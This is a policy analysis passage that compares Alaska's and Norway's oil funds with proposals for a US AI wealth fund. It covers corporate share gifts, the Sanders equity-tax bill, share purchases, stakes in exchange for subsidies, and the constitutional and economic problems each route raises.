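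Legislators chose to put most of that protected money into the principal. Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource* lists $27.6 billion that they moved from earnings to keep up with inflation and $8.3 billion in special deposits, together about 60% of the principal. The constitution required none of these transfers, but only a constitutional amendment can take the money back out, and that needs two-thirds of both houses and a majority of voters. Prudent legislators could therefore bind their successors in a good year, which a company's board cannot do with a pledge.

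The lock protects the principal's dollar value but not its purchasing power. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, the state agency that runs the fund, estimated that a $1.5 billion inflation transfer was needed for the year to June 2026, but legislators approved none. If they skipped the transfer every year and inflation ran at 2.5%, today's principal would lose more than a fifth of its purchasing power in ten years.

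Since the 2019 fiscal year, a statute has also limited how much the state may draw from the reserve. The limit is 5% of the fund's average value over five of the previous six years. For the year to June 2027, that average is $79.9 billion and the draw is $4.0 billion, about two-thirds of the state's general revenue.

| Decision | Norway | Alaska |
|---|---|---|
| How much oil money enters the fund | Ordinary law: all the state's net oil income | Constitution: at least 25% of royalties. Ordinary law: 50% for newer leases |
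| Whether politicians may spend the capital | Yes, by a majority in parliament | Principal: only after a constitutional amendment. Earnings: yes, by a majority |
| How much to spend each year | A political guideline of 3% | An ordinary law with a limit of 5% |
| What individuals receive | No direct payment | A dividend that legislators set each year |

The two accounts could conflict with the draw. The Legislative Finance Division's *Overview of the Governor's FY27 Budget* (2026), written by the legislature's budget analysts, assumes that the fund will realise income of 6.2% a year. The draw takes 5% and inflation another 2.5%, which together exceed that income, so the reserve shrinks. The analysts estimate a 33% chance that the reserve will fail to cover a full draw at some point between the 2027 and 2036 fiscal years. Alaska could then have tens of billions of dollars in its fund but too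 little that it was allowed to spend.

The corporation proposes to merge the accounts and write a limit on withdrawals into the constitution. Brad Keithley, a campaigner for a larger dividend, objects that a merger would let the state keep spending in bad years by drawing on money that is now off limits (Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment*). Both are right about how a merger would work. A single account would protect the fund's real value better than the present lock does if the limit were firm, but less well if legislators could waive it.

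### The dividend and the 2016 veto

The legislature first planned to pay larger dividends to people who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court struck that plan down in 1982 as unequal treatment, and since then every eligible resident, child or adult, has received the same amount. A statute sets out the formula:

dividend = 21% × the fund's net income over five years × 50% ÷ number of eligible residents

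Because 21% of five years' income is slightly more than one average year's income, residents are due about half of what the fund earns in a typical year under the formula. The state paid out $31.3 billion in dividends from 1982 to 2024, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. Someone who had collected every payment up to 2026 would have received about $55,000.

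The formula governed payments from 1983 to 2015. Then oil prices fell, leaving the state with a large budget deficit. In 2016 the legislature set aside $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed part of it, leaving $695.65 million. He did so rather than draw deeper into savings, according to Commonwealth North's *Permanent fund has been permanent for 50 years* (2026). The legislature could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters vote, but it didn't hold one. Each resident got $1,022, about half of what they had expected.

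State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. Alaska's constitution forbids the state to reserve revenue in advance for a special purpose, because its drafters wanted each year's legislature and governor to control spending. The 1976 amendment made an exception for the royalties that go into the fund. It also said that the fund's income would go to the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". Wielechowski argued that these words let the legislature make the dividend automatic, so that the governor could not veto it.

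The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). It held that the exception covered money going into the fund, not money coming out. It found no sign in the debates, ballot or newspapers of 1976 that voters had meant to give away so much control over the budget. The legislature had voted the money for the dividend every year since 1982, apparently because it feared this problem. Without another amendment, the court concluded, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

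Alaskans had taken the dividend for granted for over thirty years, and the statute still contains the formula. But the promise fails the first question of the four-part test because residents had no right to the money, even though they could get a case heard.

| Year | Paid to each resident | Approximate amount under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | Just over $2,000 |
| 2017 | $1,100 | $2,350 |
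| 2023 | $1,312 | $3,900 |
| 2024 | $1,702, including $298 of energy relief | $3,500 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | $3,800 |
| 2026 | $1,200, including $200 of energy relief | $3,800 |

The formula figures are estimates from the time, taken from Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017); the Juneau Empire's *This year’s official Permanent Fund dividend* for 2023 and its *$1,000 PFD approved by legislative conference committee* for 2025; the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024); and the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote* for 2026. The Permanent Fund Dividend Division announced the latest payment in *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). From 2023 to 2026 a resident received $5,214 in total, about a third of the roughly $15,000 the formula would have paid.

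Legislators had a serious reason for this. A full dividend for the 2027 fiscal year would have cost about $2.4 billion, far more than the state spends on schools, and the governor's budget that included it had a $1.5 billion deficit. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980, so the dividend and public services are paid from the same money. But cutting the dividend takes as much from a child in a poor village as from an oil executive, whereas an income tax would take more from the executive.

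Politics has also affected the timing of larger dividends. Payments go out in October, and Brooks (2025) observed in *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* that legislators had approved larger ones in election years. The pattern holds for every year from 2021 to 2026. The largest payment, $3,284 including energy relief, came in the election year of 2022, and the next year's was 60% lower. In 2026, though, the payment rose only because it included energy relief.

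The Alaska House voted 22 to 18 for an amendment to guarantee the dividend, five votes short of the two-thirds it needed, the Juneau Empire reported in *Alaska House votes down constitutional guarantee for Permanent Fund dividend*. Walker, running for governor again in 2026, wanted to end the programme with a final payment of $10,000 (Stone (2026), *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*). With about 625,000 recipients, that would cost some $6 billion. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, who won the election, plans to seek changes to the fund's constitutional clause and has said that a protected dividend could be part of a wider deal, according to Keithley. For now, the legislature and governor agree on the amount each year.

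### Do people work less when they get a dividend?

Nearly everyone in Alaska gets the dividend, so researchers can't compare recipients with similar neighbours who don't get it. Jones and Marinescu instead compared Alaska up to 2014 with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states. They chose the weights so that the average resembled Alaska before 1982 in employment, industries, ages and education. They then repeated the comparison for other states and starting years to see how often a gap as large would appear by chance.

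They found no effect on employment. The share of people with a job was only 0.1 percentage points higher than in the synthetic Alaska. The share working part-time rose by 1.8 points, or 17%. Some full-time workers may have cut their hours, or some people who hadn't worked before may have taken part-time jobs.

Jones and Marinescu used studies of lottery winners to calculate that the dividend alone should have lowered employment by about 1.7 percentage points, because people with more money can afford to work less. But Alaskans also spend their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then hire more staff, and earlier research suggested that this would add about 1 point. The expected net fall of 0.7 points is small, and their main estimate was slightly better.

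This is the best evidence on the dividend's long-run effect, but it is imprecise. A few alternative versions of Jones and Marinescu's analysis put the rise in employment at about 2.8 percentage points instead of 0.1, so the estimate depends partly on how they set up the comparison. Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer (2023), in *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes*, add that Alaska was unusual in 1982. Companies had finished the Trans-Alaska Pipeline five years earlier, and the state had just repealed its income tax. Either could have changed how much people worked.

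Bibler and colleagues instead looked at the months just after each payment, using year-to-year changes in the size of the dividend. For each extra $1,000 per person, women with jobs worked 1.25 fewer hours a week in those months, while men became 1.7 percentage points more likely to have a job. Overall, they estimate that an extra $1,000 reduces work by 0.8% over the year.

So a dividend of one or two thousand dollars doesn't seem to make many people stop working. It also helps the poor, and Berman (2024), in *A rising tide that lifts all boats*, credits it with a long-term reduction in poverty. But we can't infer much from either finding about a citizens' dividend large enough to live on, which some people hope AI will one day pay for.

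### Funds that ran down

The Canadian province of Alberta opened its Heritage Savings Trust Fund in 1976, the same year that Alaskans voted for theirs. It began by saving 30% of its oil and gas revenue, cut this to 15% in the early 1980s and stopped altogether in 1987. It also spent most of what the fund earned. The fund was worth about C$12 billion in 1987 and still less than C$20 billion thirty years later, so it hadn't kept up with inflation. In return, Albertans got benefits that included low taxes and no provincial sales tax. But no constitutional clause required the province to keep saving, so each government could decide that current needs were more important.

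Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, lost nearly all the money it had saved from mining phosphate, a fertiliser. After independence it took over the mining and built up a trust worth more than A$1 billion. Its governments borrowed heavily against the money, put some of it into hotels and a failed London musical, and lost more to fraud and poor advice. In 2004, with most of the phosphate already mined, creditors took control of its Australian properties, including a 52-storey tower in Melbourne.

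Chad's oil fund had an outside enforcer, the World Bank. In 1999 Chad passed a law to save 10% of its direct oil income for future generations, which the Bank had made a condition of its support for a pipeline to the coast of Cameroon. Oil started to flow in 2003. Within three years Chad had abolished the savings fund and freed more of the money for its security forces. The Bank suspended its loans but soon accepted a compromise. In 2008 Chad repaid what it owed on the pipeline, and the arrangement ended. The Bank's threats no longer worked because Chad now earned far more from oil than the Bank could withhold.

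Norway's fund has lasted without constitutional protection like Alaska's, although Alberta's experience makes such protection look essential. Norway had a stable democracy and a capable tax office long before it had oil, and it could already pay for its public services through ordinary taxes. It also publishes what the fund holds, which would have made losses like Nauru's hard to hide. There are too few cases to say which of these mattered most. Chad's case suggests that a government keeps a promise to an outsider only as long as the outsider has something it needs.

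### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon described a similar shift in power between governments and foreign companies in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a company builds a mine or an oil platform, it can go elsewhere, so the government has to offer attractive terms. Once the company has built it, moving is no longer practical, so the original bargain becomes obsolete and the government can demand more. The company will usually stay as long as its future income exceeds its running costs, even if it never recovers what it spent on construction.

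Norway offered oil companies mild tax terms in the 1960s, when nobody knew whether the North Sea held oil worth extracting. It introduced the special petroleum tax in 1975, after companies had found large fields and the price of oil had quadrupled. The companies complained about the tax but stayed in Norway.

A government's power to tax oil has limits, because even an old oil province needs new wells, and companies may not develop new fields if the government taxes existing ones too heavily. Alaska sharply raised its tax on oil production in 2007, thirty years after companies finished the pipeline. It cut the tax in 2013, after complaints that investment was going elsewhere.

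### Would it work for AI?

The largest difference between oil and AI is who owned the resource. Norway and Alaska owned their oil and let companies extract it on conditions, so they never had to take it from anyone. AI companies already belong to their founders, staff and investors. The state has no similar legal title to them, though the public arguably has a moral claim, since the companies trained their models on what millions of people wrote and built on research that taxpayers funded. The state would have to tax the companies, buy their shares or accept shares as a gift.

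If an oil company leaves a country, the oil stays, and the state can license the field to another company. An AI company's most valuable possession is a trained model, a set of files that it can copy to another country in hours. Its researchers can move too, although many would not want to relocate their families. Profits are even easier to move, because a company can assign its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other subsidiaries pay to use it.

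In the earlier example, a field costs $100 million and earns $130 million. At a 78% tax rate, the company puts in $22 million and makes a profit of $6.6 million. If a second country offered the same terms at 25%, the company would put in $75 million there and make $22.5 million. The rate of return is 30% in both countries, but the profit is more than three times as large in the second. An oil company accepts the $6.6 million because it can't move the field, whereas an AI company that can use the same model in either country has a strong reason to move.

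Some parts of an AI business are much harder to move. A data centre needs land, a building, cooling and a large supply of electricity, all of which stay where they are. The chips can be moved, but the United States controls exports of the most advanced ones. Customers don't move either, so a government can require a company to pay tax in return for access to its market, wherever the company has its headquarters. Small countries have much less bargaining power than the United States or the European Union, whose markets few AI companies could do without.

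Even the data centres tie a company down for less time than an oil field. A big field can produce for forty years, while the AI chips that account for much of a data centre's cost become uncompetitive within perhaps five, as newer ones come out. If a government raised taxes the day after a data centre opened, the company would probably keep it running until the chips were out of date and then put the next ones somewhere else. The government therefore has some leverage, but it has to attract the investment again every few years.

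Norway's bargaining position improved over time because every platform the oil companies built made them more dependent on the state. AI companies are also spending enormous sums on fixed sites, which gives the governments of those places some of the same leverage. But a company that becomes much richer and more capable may also gain influence over the laws meant to tax it, and governments may come to depend on its systems. Norway was able to wait until 1975 to ask for more, but a government that waits until AI profits are enormous may have as little leverage as the World Bank had in Chad once oil revenue was flowing.

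## How could a public fund acquire part of the AI companies?

Norway and Alaska financed their funds with oil they already owned, but a government that wants shares in AI companies has to get them from someone else. It can accept them as a gift, collect them as a tax, buy them, or require them in return for a subsidy or permit. It can also tax the companies in cash and have a fund buy shares with the money. These options differ mainly in whose agreement the government needs.

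| Route | Example | Who must agree | Law needed in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | OpenAI's offer of 5% | The company's board, perhaps its larger owners, and the government | Probably an act of Congress, so that a fund can keep the shares |
| Tax paid in shares | The Sanders bill | Congress and the president | A new tax law, which the courts would have to uphold |
| Purchase | Canada's stake in Cohere | Whoever sells the shares | A vote by Congress to spend the money |
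| Subsidy or permit | The US stake in Intel | The government and the company, which may be under pressure | A law that allows such a condition |
| Cash tax | Norway's petroleum tax | Congress and the president | A tax law and a law creating the fund |

### Gifts from the companies

In its April 2026 paper, OpenAI proposed an AI wealth fund, which it called a Public Wealth Fund. The fund would invest in both AI companies and the businesses that adopt AI, according to the passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Citizens would receive the returns directly. As The Decoder pointed out, the paper didn't settle where the money would come from. It left that to policymakers and AI companies.

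By July, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares. Investors had valued the company at $852 billion in March, so the stake would be worth $42.6 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Altman wanted every leading American developer to give the same percentage to a fund modelled on Alaska's, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. He had first proposed donating shares to the Trump administration in 2025, Quartz reported.

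A fund given $42.6 billion would pay each American only about $6 a year. The table below assumes that a fund pays out 5% of its value annually, that the population is about 335 million, which matches the calculation in Columbia Gorge News, and that Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, roughly its value when it listed in November.

| What the fund holds | Value | Yearly payout | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
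| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI and 5% of Anthropic | $118 billion | $5.9 billion | $18 |
| 5% of every company in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $35 billion | $104 |
| 50% of every company in Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,045 |

Altman proposed a much bigger plan in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. An American Equity Fund would be funded by taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value every year, payable in shares, and privately owned land at the same rate, payable in cash. Every adult would get a yearly payment, which Altman thought could reach about $13,500 within a decade. Two years of the company tax would take about as much of OpenAI as the entire 2026 offer, and ten years would take 22%. The 2021 plan was also compulsory and covered large companies in every industry.

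To give away 5% of itself, a company has to issue about 5.3 new shares for every 100 that already exist, which dilutes existing shareholders. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake would fall to 24.7%, costing it about $11 billion at the March valuation. Roughly a quarter of OpenAI's gift to the public would therefore come from a charity that is already supposed to benefit the public. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee the Foundation, could reasonably ask why the Foundation should pay. OpenAI could spare it by asking investors and staff to bear the whole cost, but they would have to agree.

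OpenAI's directors would also need a business reason for the gift, and the obvious one is government goodwill. When the offer became public, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Seeking goodwill would help the directors defend the payment legally, but it also makes the payment look less like a gift. Critics object to the offer for this reason. Investors told Axios that it looked like a publicity stunt or a political move. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggested that the companies might want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit.

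The government also faces legal obstacles. Existing law lets the Treasury accept gifts of shares to reduce the national debt, but requires it to sell them. Keeping the shares and paying the returns to citizens would need a new law, and Axios also reported that a deal would probably require an act of Congress. In February 2025 Trump signed an executive order calling for a sovereign wealth fund, but Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that an executive order can't create one.

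According to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, officials have also discussed putting AI shares into Trump Accounts, the children's investment accounts that Congress created in 2025. This too would require legislation, because the law restricts those accounts to low-cost index funds.

No other developer has publicly matched the offer. The Financial Times named Anthropic, Google and Meta as possible participants, but none had commented when The Next Web wrote about it. Anthropic has also set aside 5% of its shares, but in a fund it owns. It had earlier listed national sovereign wealth funds among possible responses to AI's economic effects. More recently, it argued for capital accounts, which would give people their own investments, with priority for workers whose jobs AI threatens. Roll Call reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that taxes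 on companies or capital gains could pay for long-term income support.

Trump favours government stakes that AI companies agree to voluntarily. Axios's *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) contrasted this with Sanders's compulsory tax, and calculated that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. Trump has not said what percentage the government wants or what companies would get in return. As of July the White House had released no details, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

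### The Sanders bill

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. The company would have to pay in newly issued shares, even if its charter limits how many it may issue or requires approval to issue them.

People can read "a 50% tax on equity" in two ways. If a company with 100 shares issues 50 new ones to the fund, the fund owns 50 out of 150, which is only a third. To give the fund half, the company has to issue 100. The bill requires 100, because the Treasury must hold 50% of all the shares "immediately after the tax has been paid". American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis by a centre-right think tank, reads it the same way. In general, if the fund is to own a fraction s of the company:

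new shares = existing shares × s ÷ (1 − s)

A founder who owned 10% before the tax would own 5% afterwards. If a company underpaid, the penalty would raise the rate from 50% to 60%, so a company with 100 shares would have to issue 150 new shares. The penalty for failing to file a return is $1 million, which is negligible for a company of this size.

Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the company would owe the fund more shares whenever it issued new ones. If it sold 20 shares to investors, or gave them to staff as pay, it would have to issue another 20 to the fund to keep the fund's stake at half.

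The bill covers much more than the well-known AI laboratories. It applies to companies that develop, distribute or sell a model trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a scale typical of large recent models. It also applies to big data centres, the chips and servers inside them, and advanced robotics, regardless of how much computing is used for training. A maker of warehouse robots with $201 million in sales could owe the fund a 50% stake even if it had never trained a large model. *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), published by a libertarian magazine, called the choice of gross receipts "savvy". Using gross receipts means a company can't avoid the tax by reporting a loss, as it could under the windfall clause.

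This wide scope also explains how Sanders's office reaches $7 trillion. Half of OpenAI would supply $426 billion, and half of Anthropic would supply $750 billion at its listing price. Most of the rest would presumably have to come from chip makers and the AI operations of companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft.

Those large technology companies also sell things that have little to do with AI. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, they would have to split off their AI businesses, and the tax would apply only to those businesses. Missing the deadline wouldn't delay the tax. Ninety days is very little time to split up a large company. AT&T took about two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in 1982.

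The bill would also bar any company with a non-AI business from holding an AI company. If courts read "hold" literally, Microsoft would have to give up its roughly 27% stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google would have to give up their shares in Anthropic.

A split creates a new way to avoid the tax. Google uses its AI models in its search engine, which earns money from advertising. After a split, Google's shareholders would own all of the search company but only half of the AI company, so they would gain if the AI company sold its models to the search company too cheaply. Tax authorities already struggle to police prices between related companies. The bill forbids the two companies from sharing directors or officers, which would help, but at first they would still have the same private shareholders.

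### Could the fund pay $1,000 a year?

The bill sets the fund's yearly payout at 5% of its average market value, less running costs. According to Roll Call, Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends and conceded that many AI companies aren't profitable.

For the fund to receive $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders own the other half. That is more than all AI-related investment in the United States in 2026, which the Congressional Research Service puts at close to $600 billion.

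If the AI companies instead paid out 1% of their value, close to the average for large American companies, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $209 per person. To pay $1,000 each, the fund would have to sell shares, but under the bill no payout can require a sale. So $1,000 is a fair estimate of what a 5% payout would be worth, but the fund probably couldn't produce that much cash in its early years.

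### Buying shares

Buying shares is the simplest route legally because everyone involved agrees to it. On 29 October 2026, Canada announced that it would invest up to C$1.6 billion in the AI company Cohere, as Trinh (2026) reports in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*. Britain launched a £500 million fund for AI start-ups the same year. China has invested through state-backed venture funds for over a decade. Among Chinese AI companies that had raised both state and private venture capital, 71% had received the state's money first, according to a study cited by the Congressional Research Service.

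These governments mainly want a domestic AI industry. Buying shares is a limited way to share wealth, because the public spends $1 billion of its own money to get $1 billion of shares. The public gains only if the shares earn more than the government pays to borrow, or more than it would have gained by spending the money on something else. Buying half of the companies in Sanders's estimate would cost $7 trillion, more than the federal government collects in taxes in a year.

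Cost was already an obstacle in 2020, when O'Keefe and colleagues considered an earlier version of the idea, a Sovereign Automation Fund. Six years of rising share prices have made that obstacle much bigger. A fund that had bought early would have needed far less money, but it would have had to guess which companies would succeed.

### Shares in return for subsidies or permits

In August 2025 the US government acquired 9.9% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion. It had already awarded Intel most of this money as grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support US chip manufacturing, and the rest through a programme to make secure chips. The Trump administration turned these awards into a purchase of shares. Intel agreed, but its bargaining position was poor because it needed the money and, two weeks earlier, Trump had called for its chief executive to resign.

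By July 2026, Axios reported, Intel's shares had risen nearly 400%, making the government's stake worth more than $40 billion. That was about as much as OpenAI was offering, and the government got the stake for money it was going to pay Intel anyway. The gain is weak evidence of how the next such deal would turn out, because chip makers' shares were rising generally. Americans haven't received a dividend from it, because the government holds the shares itself and no fund exists to pay out the gains. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* counted about $10 billion of federal money committed in exchange for shares in private companies, most of it for Intel.

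This route would be harder with the leading AI developers, because they have found plenty of private money and don't need federal grants. However, they still depend on federal permission. The government controls exports of advanced chips, and by 2026 it was also influencing when companies could release their strongest models. It has already traded permission for a stake once, when it approved the Japanese company Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel on the condition that it receive a "golden share", which carries special rights over the company's decisions (IANS, 2026).

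A government may lack the legal power to charge for permission. In 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a federal statute forbids fees for export licences. But a company that wants the licence has little reason to sue, and others may not have the right to. The method can therefore work for years without a court approving it, but a later administration could drop it without asking Congress.

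### Taxing in cash

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, wrote "JUST. TAX. THEM." when the OpenAI offer became public. A cash tax needs a vote in Congress, but not the companies' agreement. Axios listed several possible versions, including a share of pre-tax profits and a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. In 2017, Bill Gates suggested a tax on robots.

The law on taxing profits is settled, and the fund could invest the proceeds in companies all over the world, as Norway's does. But a profits tax raises money slowly. An extra 10% tax on pre-tax profits would have raised about $16 billion from Alphabet in 2025, or a little under $50 per American, and nothing from OpenAI, which made a loss. A tax on tokens would raise money even from companies that make a loss, but they would probably pass much of it on to their customers. It would also raise less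 per task if models needed fewer tokens to do the same work.

In May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, the South Korean president's chief policy aide, suggested a citizens' dividend financed by the extra tax revenue from the AI boom. Such a scheme doesn't require the government to acquire shares or rely on a new legal theory. But it pays out only while the boom lasts, unless the government saves some of the money.

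### Would the Constitution allow a tax in shares?

The Congressional Research Service notes that the companies or their shareholders might challenge the Sanders bill's constitutionality if it became law. They would have two serious arguments.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, normally the market price, when it takes private property for public use. If courts treated the tax as a taking, the government would owe $7 trillion for $7 trillion of shares, making the scheme pointless.

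Taxes are not usually takings, and the Supreme Court called this "beyond dispute" in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013). But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) it ruled that the government had to compensate raisin growers when it made them hand over part of their crop. Shareholders would argue that their shares are like the raisins. The government could correctly reply that it is taking new shares, which nobody owned before, but all the value of those shares comes from the old ones. The bill would look more like an ordinary tax if companies could pay in cash, although few could raise half their market value.

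The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, except an income tax, among the states by population. A $7 trillion tax would come to about $21,000 per resident. West Virginia, with about 1.8 million people and hardly any AI companies, would have to supply about $37 billion. Such a tax could not work in practice, so the bill depends on courts accepting that it imposes an excise, a tax on an activity.

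The Supreme Court has sometimes interpreted excises broadly. In *Flint v. Stone Tracy Company* (1911), it upheld a tax on the privilege of doing business as a corporation, measured by the corporation's income. Sanders's drafters have followed this model by describing their tax as one on "systemically important AI activity". But the amount depends on the company's value and hardly at all on its activity. One company could owe $1 billion and another with the same AI sales $100 billion, because investors expected more from the second.

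In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a one-time tax on American shareholders for their portion of foreign companies' undistributed income. The majority said it wasn't deciding whether Congress could tax holdings or wealth. But four of the nine justices indicated that a gain isn't taxable income until someone has realised it, for example by selling the shares, so the court could well strike down a tax on ownership. Neither constitutional problem arises if Congress taxes profits in cash or if companies give their shares voluntarily.

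DeHaven makes a more basic objection, that AI, unlike Norwegian or Alaskan oil, never belonged to the government. The bill, however, declares AI itself "a public resource", and Sanders defends this in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* by arguing that the companies used other people's work without asking or paying. That argument fits poorly with an equal payment to every American. If companies took the work of writers and programmers, those people have the best claim to compensation, and many of them live outside the United States.

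### Would companies invest less, or leave?

A tax on existing shares can discourage future investments, though not those already made. The Sanders bill does so in a way its supporters may not have intended.

Suppose a company is worth $200 million and the fund owns half of it. The company wants to build a $20 million data centre and sells new shares to pay for it. The new investors expect shares worth $20 million, and the company has to issue the same number to the fund for nothing. If the data centre is worth what it cost, the company is worth $220 million. The fund owns $110 million of this and the new investors own $20 million, which leaves $90 million for the earlier private owners, who had $100 million before. They break even only if the data centre is worth $40 million, twice its cost.

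The problem arises only when a company sells shares. If it pays for the data centre out of profits or borrows the money, the fund pays half the cost and gets half the gain. So the rule would do the least harm to rich companies such as Alphabet and the most to young, loss-making ones that fund themselves by selling shares, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. It would also double the cost of paying staff in shares.

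Congress could fix this by exempting shares that a company sells for cash at a fair price, and accepting that the fund's stake would shrink over time. Or the fund could buy its matching shares at the same price as the other investors. Norway's oil tax avoids the problem because the state bears 78% of the costs as well as taking 78% of the revenue. With either fix, the Sanders tax wouldn't be especially severe by Norwegian standards. The government would receive 60.5% of a company's profits in all: the ordinary corporate tax of 21%, plus the fund's half of the remaining 79% when the company paid it out.

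The threshold would also change how companies and investors behave. A company with $199 million in AI sales owes nothing, but at $201 million it owes a 50% stake. Some companies would hold their sales down or sell out to a larger rival. Start-up investors would expect to lose half of any success, so they would pay less for their shares from the beginning. A rate that rose gradually with company size, like the tax bands of the windfall clause, would remove the sudden jump.

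Companies might also leave the United States. The bill would still treat an AI company as American after a foreign company bought it if the old owners held more than half of the buyer's shares. It would also do so if the managers stayed in the United States and the group kept at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income there. A company therefore couldn't escape the bill by moving to Ireland or Bermuda only on paper, but it could escape through a real sale to foreign owners who moved the management abroad.

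The special rule also protects the tax only after a company passes the $200 million threshold, so a small laboratory could leave before it grew. The bill covers "any corporation or partnership", which on its face includes foreign ones, but the Treasury would find it very hard to make a company with no American assets issue it shares. Its best way to apply pressure would be to threaten to restrict access to American customers, chips and data centres, which would matter to most large AI companies.

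The American Action Forum argues more broadly that government shareholders would slow innovation and favour companies with political connections. Both effects depend on how the government uses its votes. A fund with non-voting shares would avoid much of the problem, but Sanders wants voting power as much as money.

### What if the shares are overvalued?

In August 2026, American share prices were historically high compared with company profits, and the Congressional Research Service notes that earlier booms in canals, railways and internet companies ended in crashes. Sanders's office answers that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses, not the government.

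That is right about the government's money, since it would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who had come to rely on the dividend would still lose income. If share prices halved and stayed there, the yearly payment would fall from $1,045 to about $520. Alaska averages its fund's value over five years to smooth such falls, whereas the Sanders bill averages over only one.

The $7 trillion estimate also assumes that the tax would not make investors value the companies less. It might, because a federal commission would hold half of the votes. If the companies lost 30% of their value, the fund would start with $4.9 trillion and pay about $730.

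Overvaluation is a stronger argument against buying shares than against taxing them or accepting them as gifts. A government that pays $100 billion for shares worth $50 billion loses $50 billion, while one that receives the same shares for nothing gains $50 billion. The second government should still be slow to promise people an income based on the $100 billion valuation.

Even if AI shares are risky, a public fund has good reason to hold them as a kind of insurance for ordinary workers, who now stand to lose if AI succeeds. If AI takes people's jobs and makes its owners very rich, the shares will probably be worth the most just when people most need the dividend. If AI disappoints, the shares will fall, but fewer people will have lost their jobs to it. This argument doesn't depend on the present share price being right, but it assumes that the fund owns the companies that profit.

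### Where the proposals stand

As of December 2026, no American AI wealth fund exists. Sanders's bill, S. 4825, will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and he will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will have majorities in both houses of the new Congress, which removes one of the obstacles reported in Roll Call in June. But most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and Trump could veto a compulsory tax. Congress can pass some tax measures with a simple majority through a special budget procedure, but the forced split of mixed businesses might not qualify. Without the split, the tax would fall on the whole of companies like Alphabet. The Constitution also requires tax bills to start in the House, so supporters would need a sponsor there.

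A voluntary fund looks easier to pass, because the president and at least one company have said they like the idea. But OpenAI and the government appear not to have announced an agreement since July, when The Decoder described the talks as still "conceptual". Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, has argued that OpenAI's 5% will look small compared with Sanders's plan and that full nationalisation is coming anyway. No company has offered more than 5%, although one that agreed with Karp would be wise to do so now.

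Stock-market listings will make it easier for a public fund to buy shares in AI companies, but harder for a government to pass a tax paid in shares. Anthropic's shares already trade publicly, and OpenAI was planning a listing at about $1 trillion, according to *OpenAI in talks to hand Trump's White House a $43bn stake* (Young, 2026). A fund can buy listed shares on any trading day at the market price, without negotiating. While a company is private, a tax that dilutes its shares mostly costs founders, staff and professional investors. Once index funds and pension funds own shares, the same tax also reduces millions of people's retirement savings.

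## Does a public shareholding give the public power over a company?

A government that acquires shares in an AI company, whether by gift, purchase or tax, may still have no influence over what the company does. A share can carry a claim on profits (a cash-flow right) and a vote at shareholder meetings. Some shares also carry a special right, such as a veto over certain decisions or the power to appoint a director. Companies can combine these rights in almost any way, so the percentage of a company the public owns is a poor measure of how much control it has.

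Even voting shares give a public fund limited power. Shareholders elect directors and vote on mergers and changes to the company's charter, but they don't vote on whether to release a new AI model. Managers make that decision, along with the board if it chooses to get involved, so a public fund that wants to stop a release needs directors who are willing to block it.

### How founders outvote everyone else

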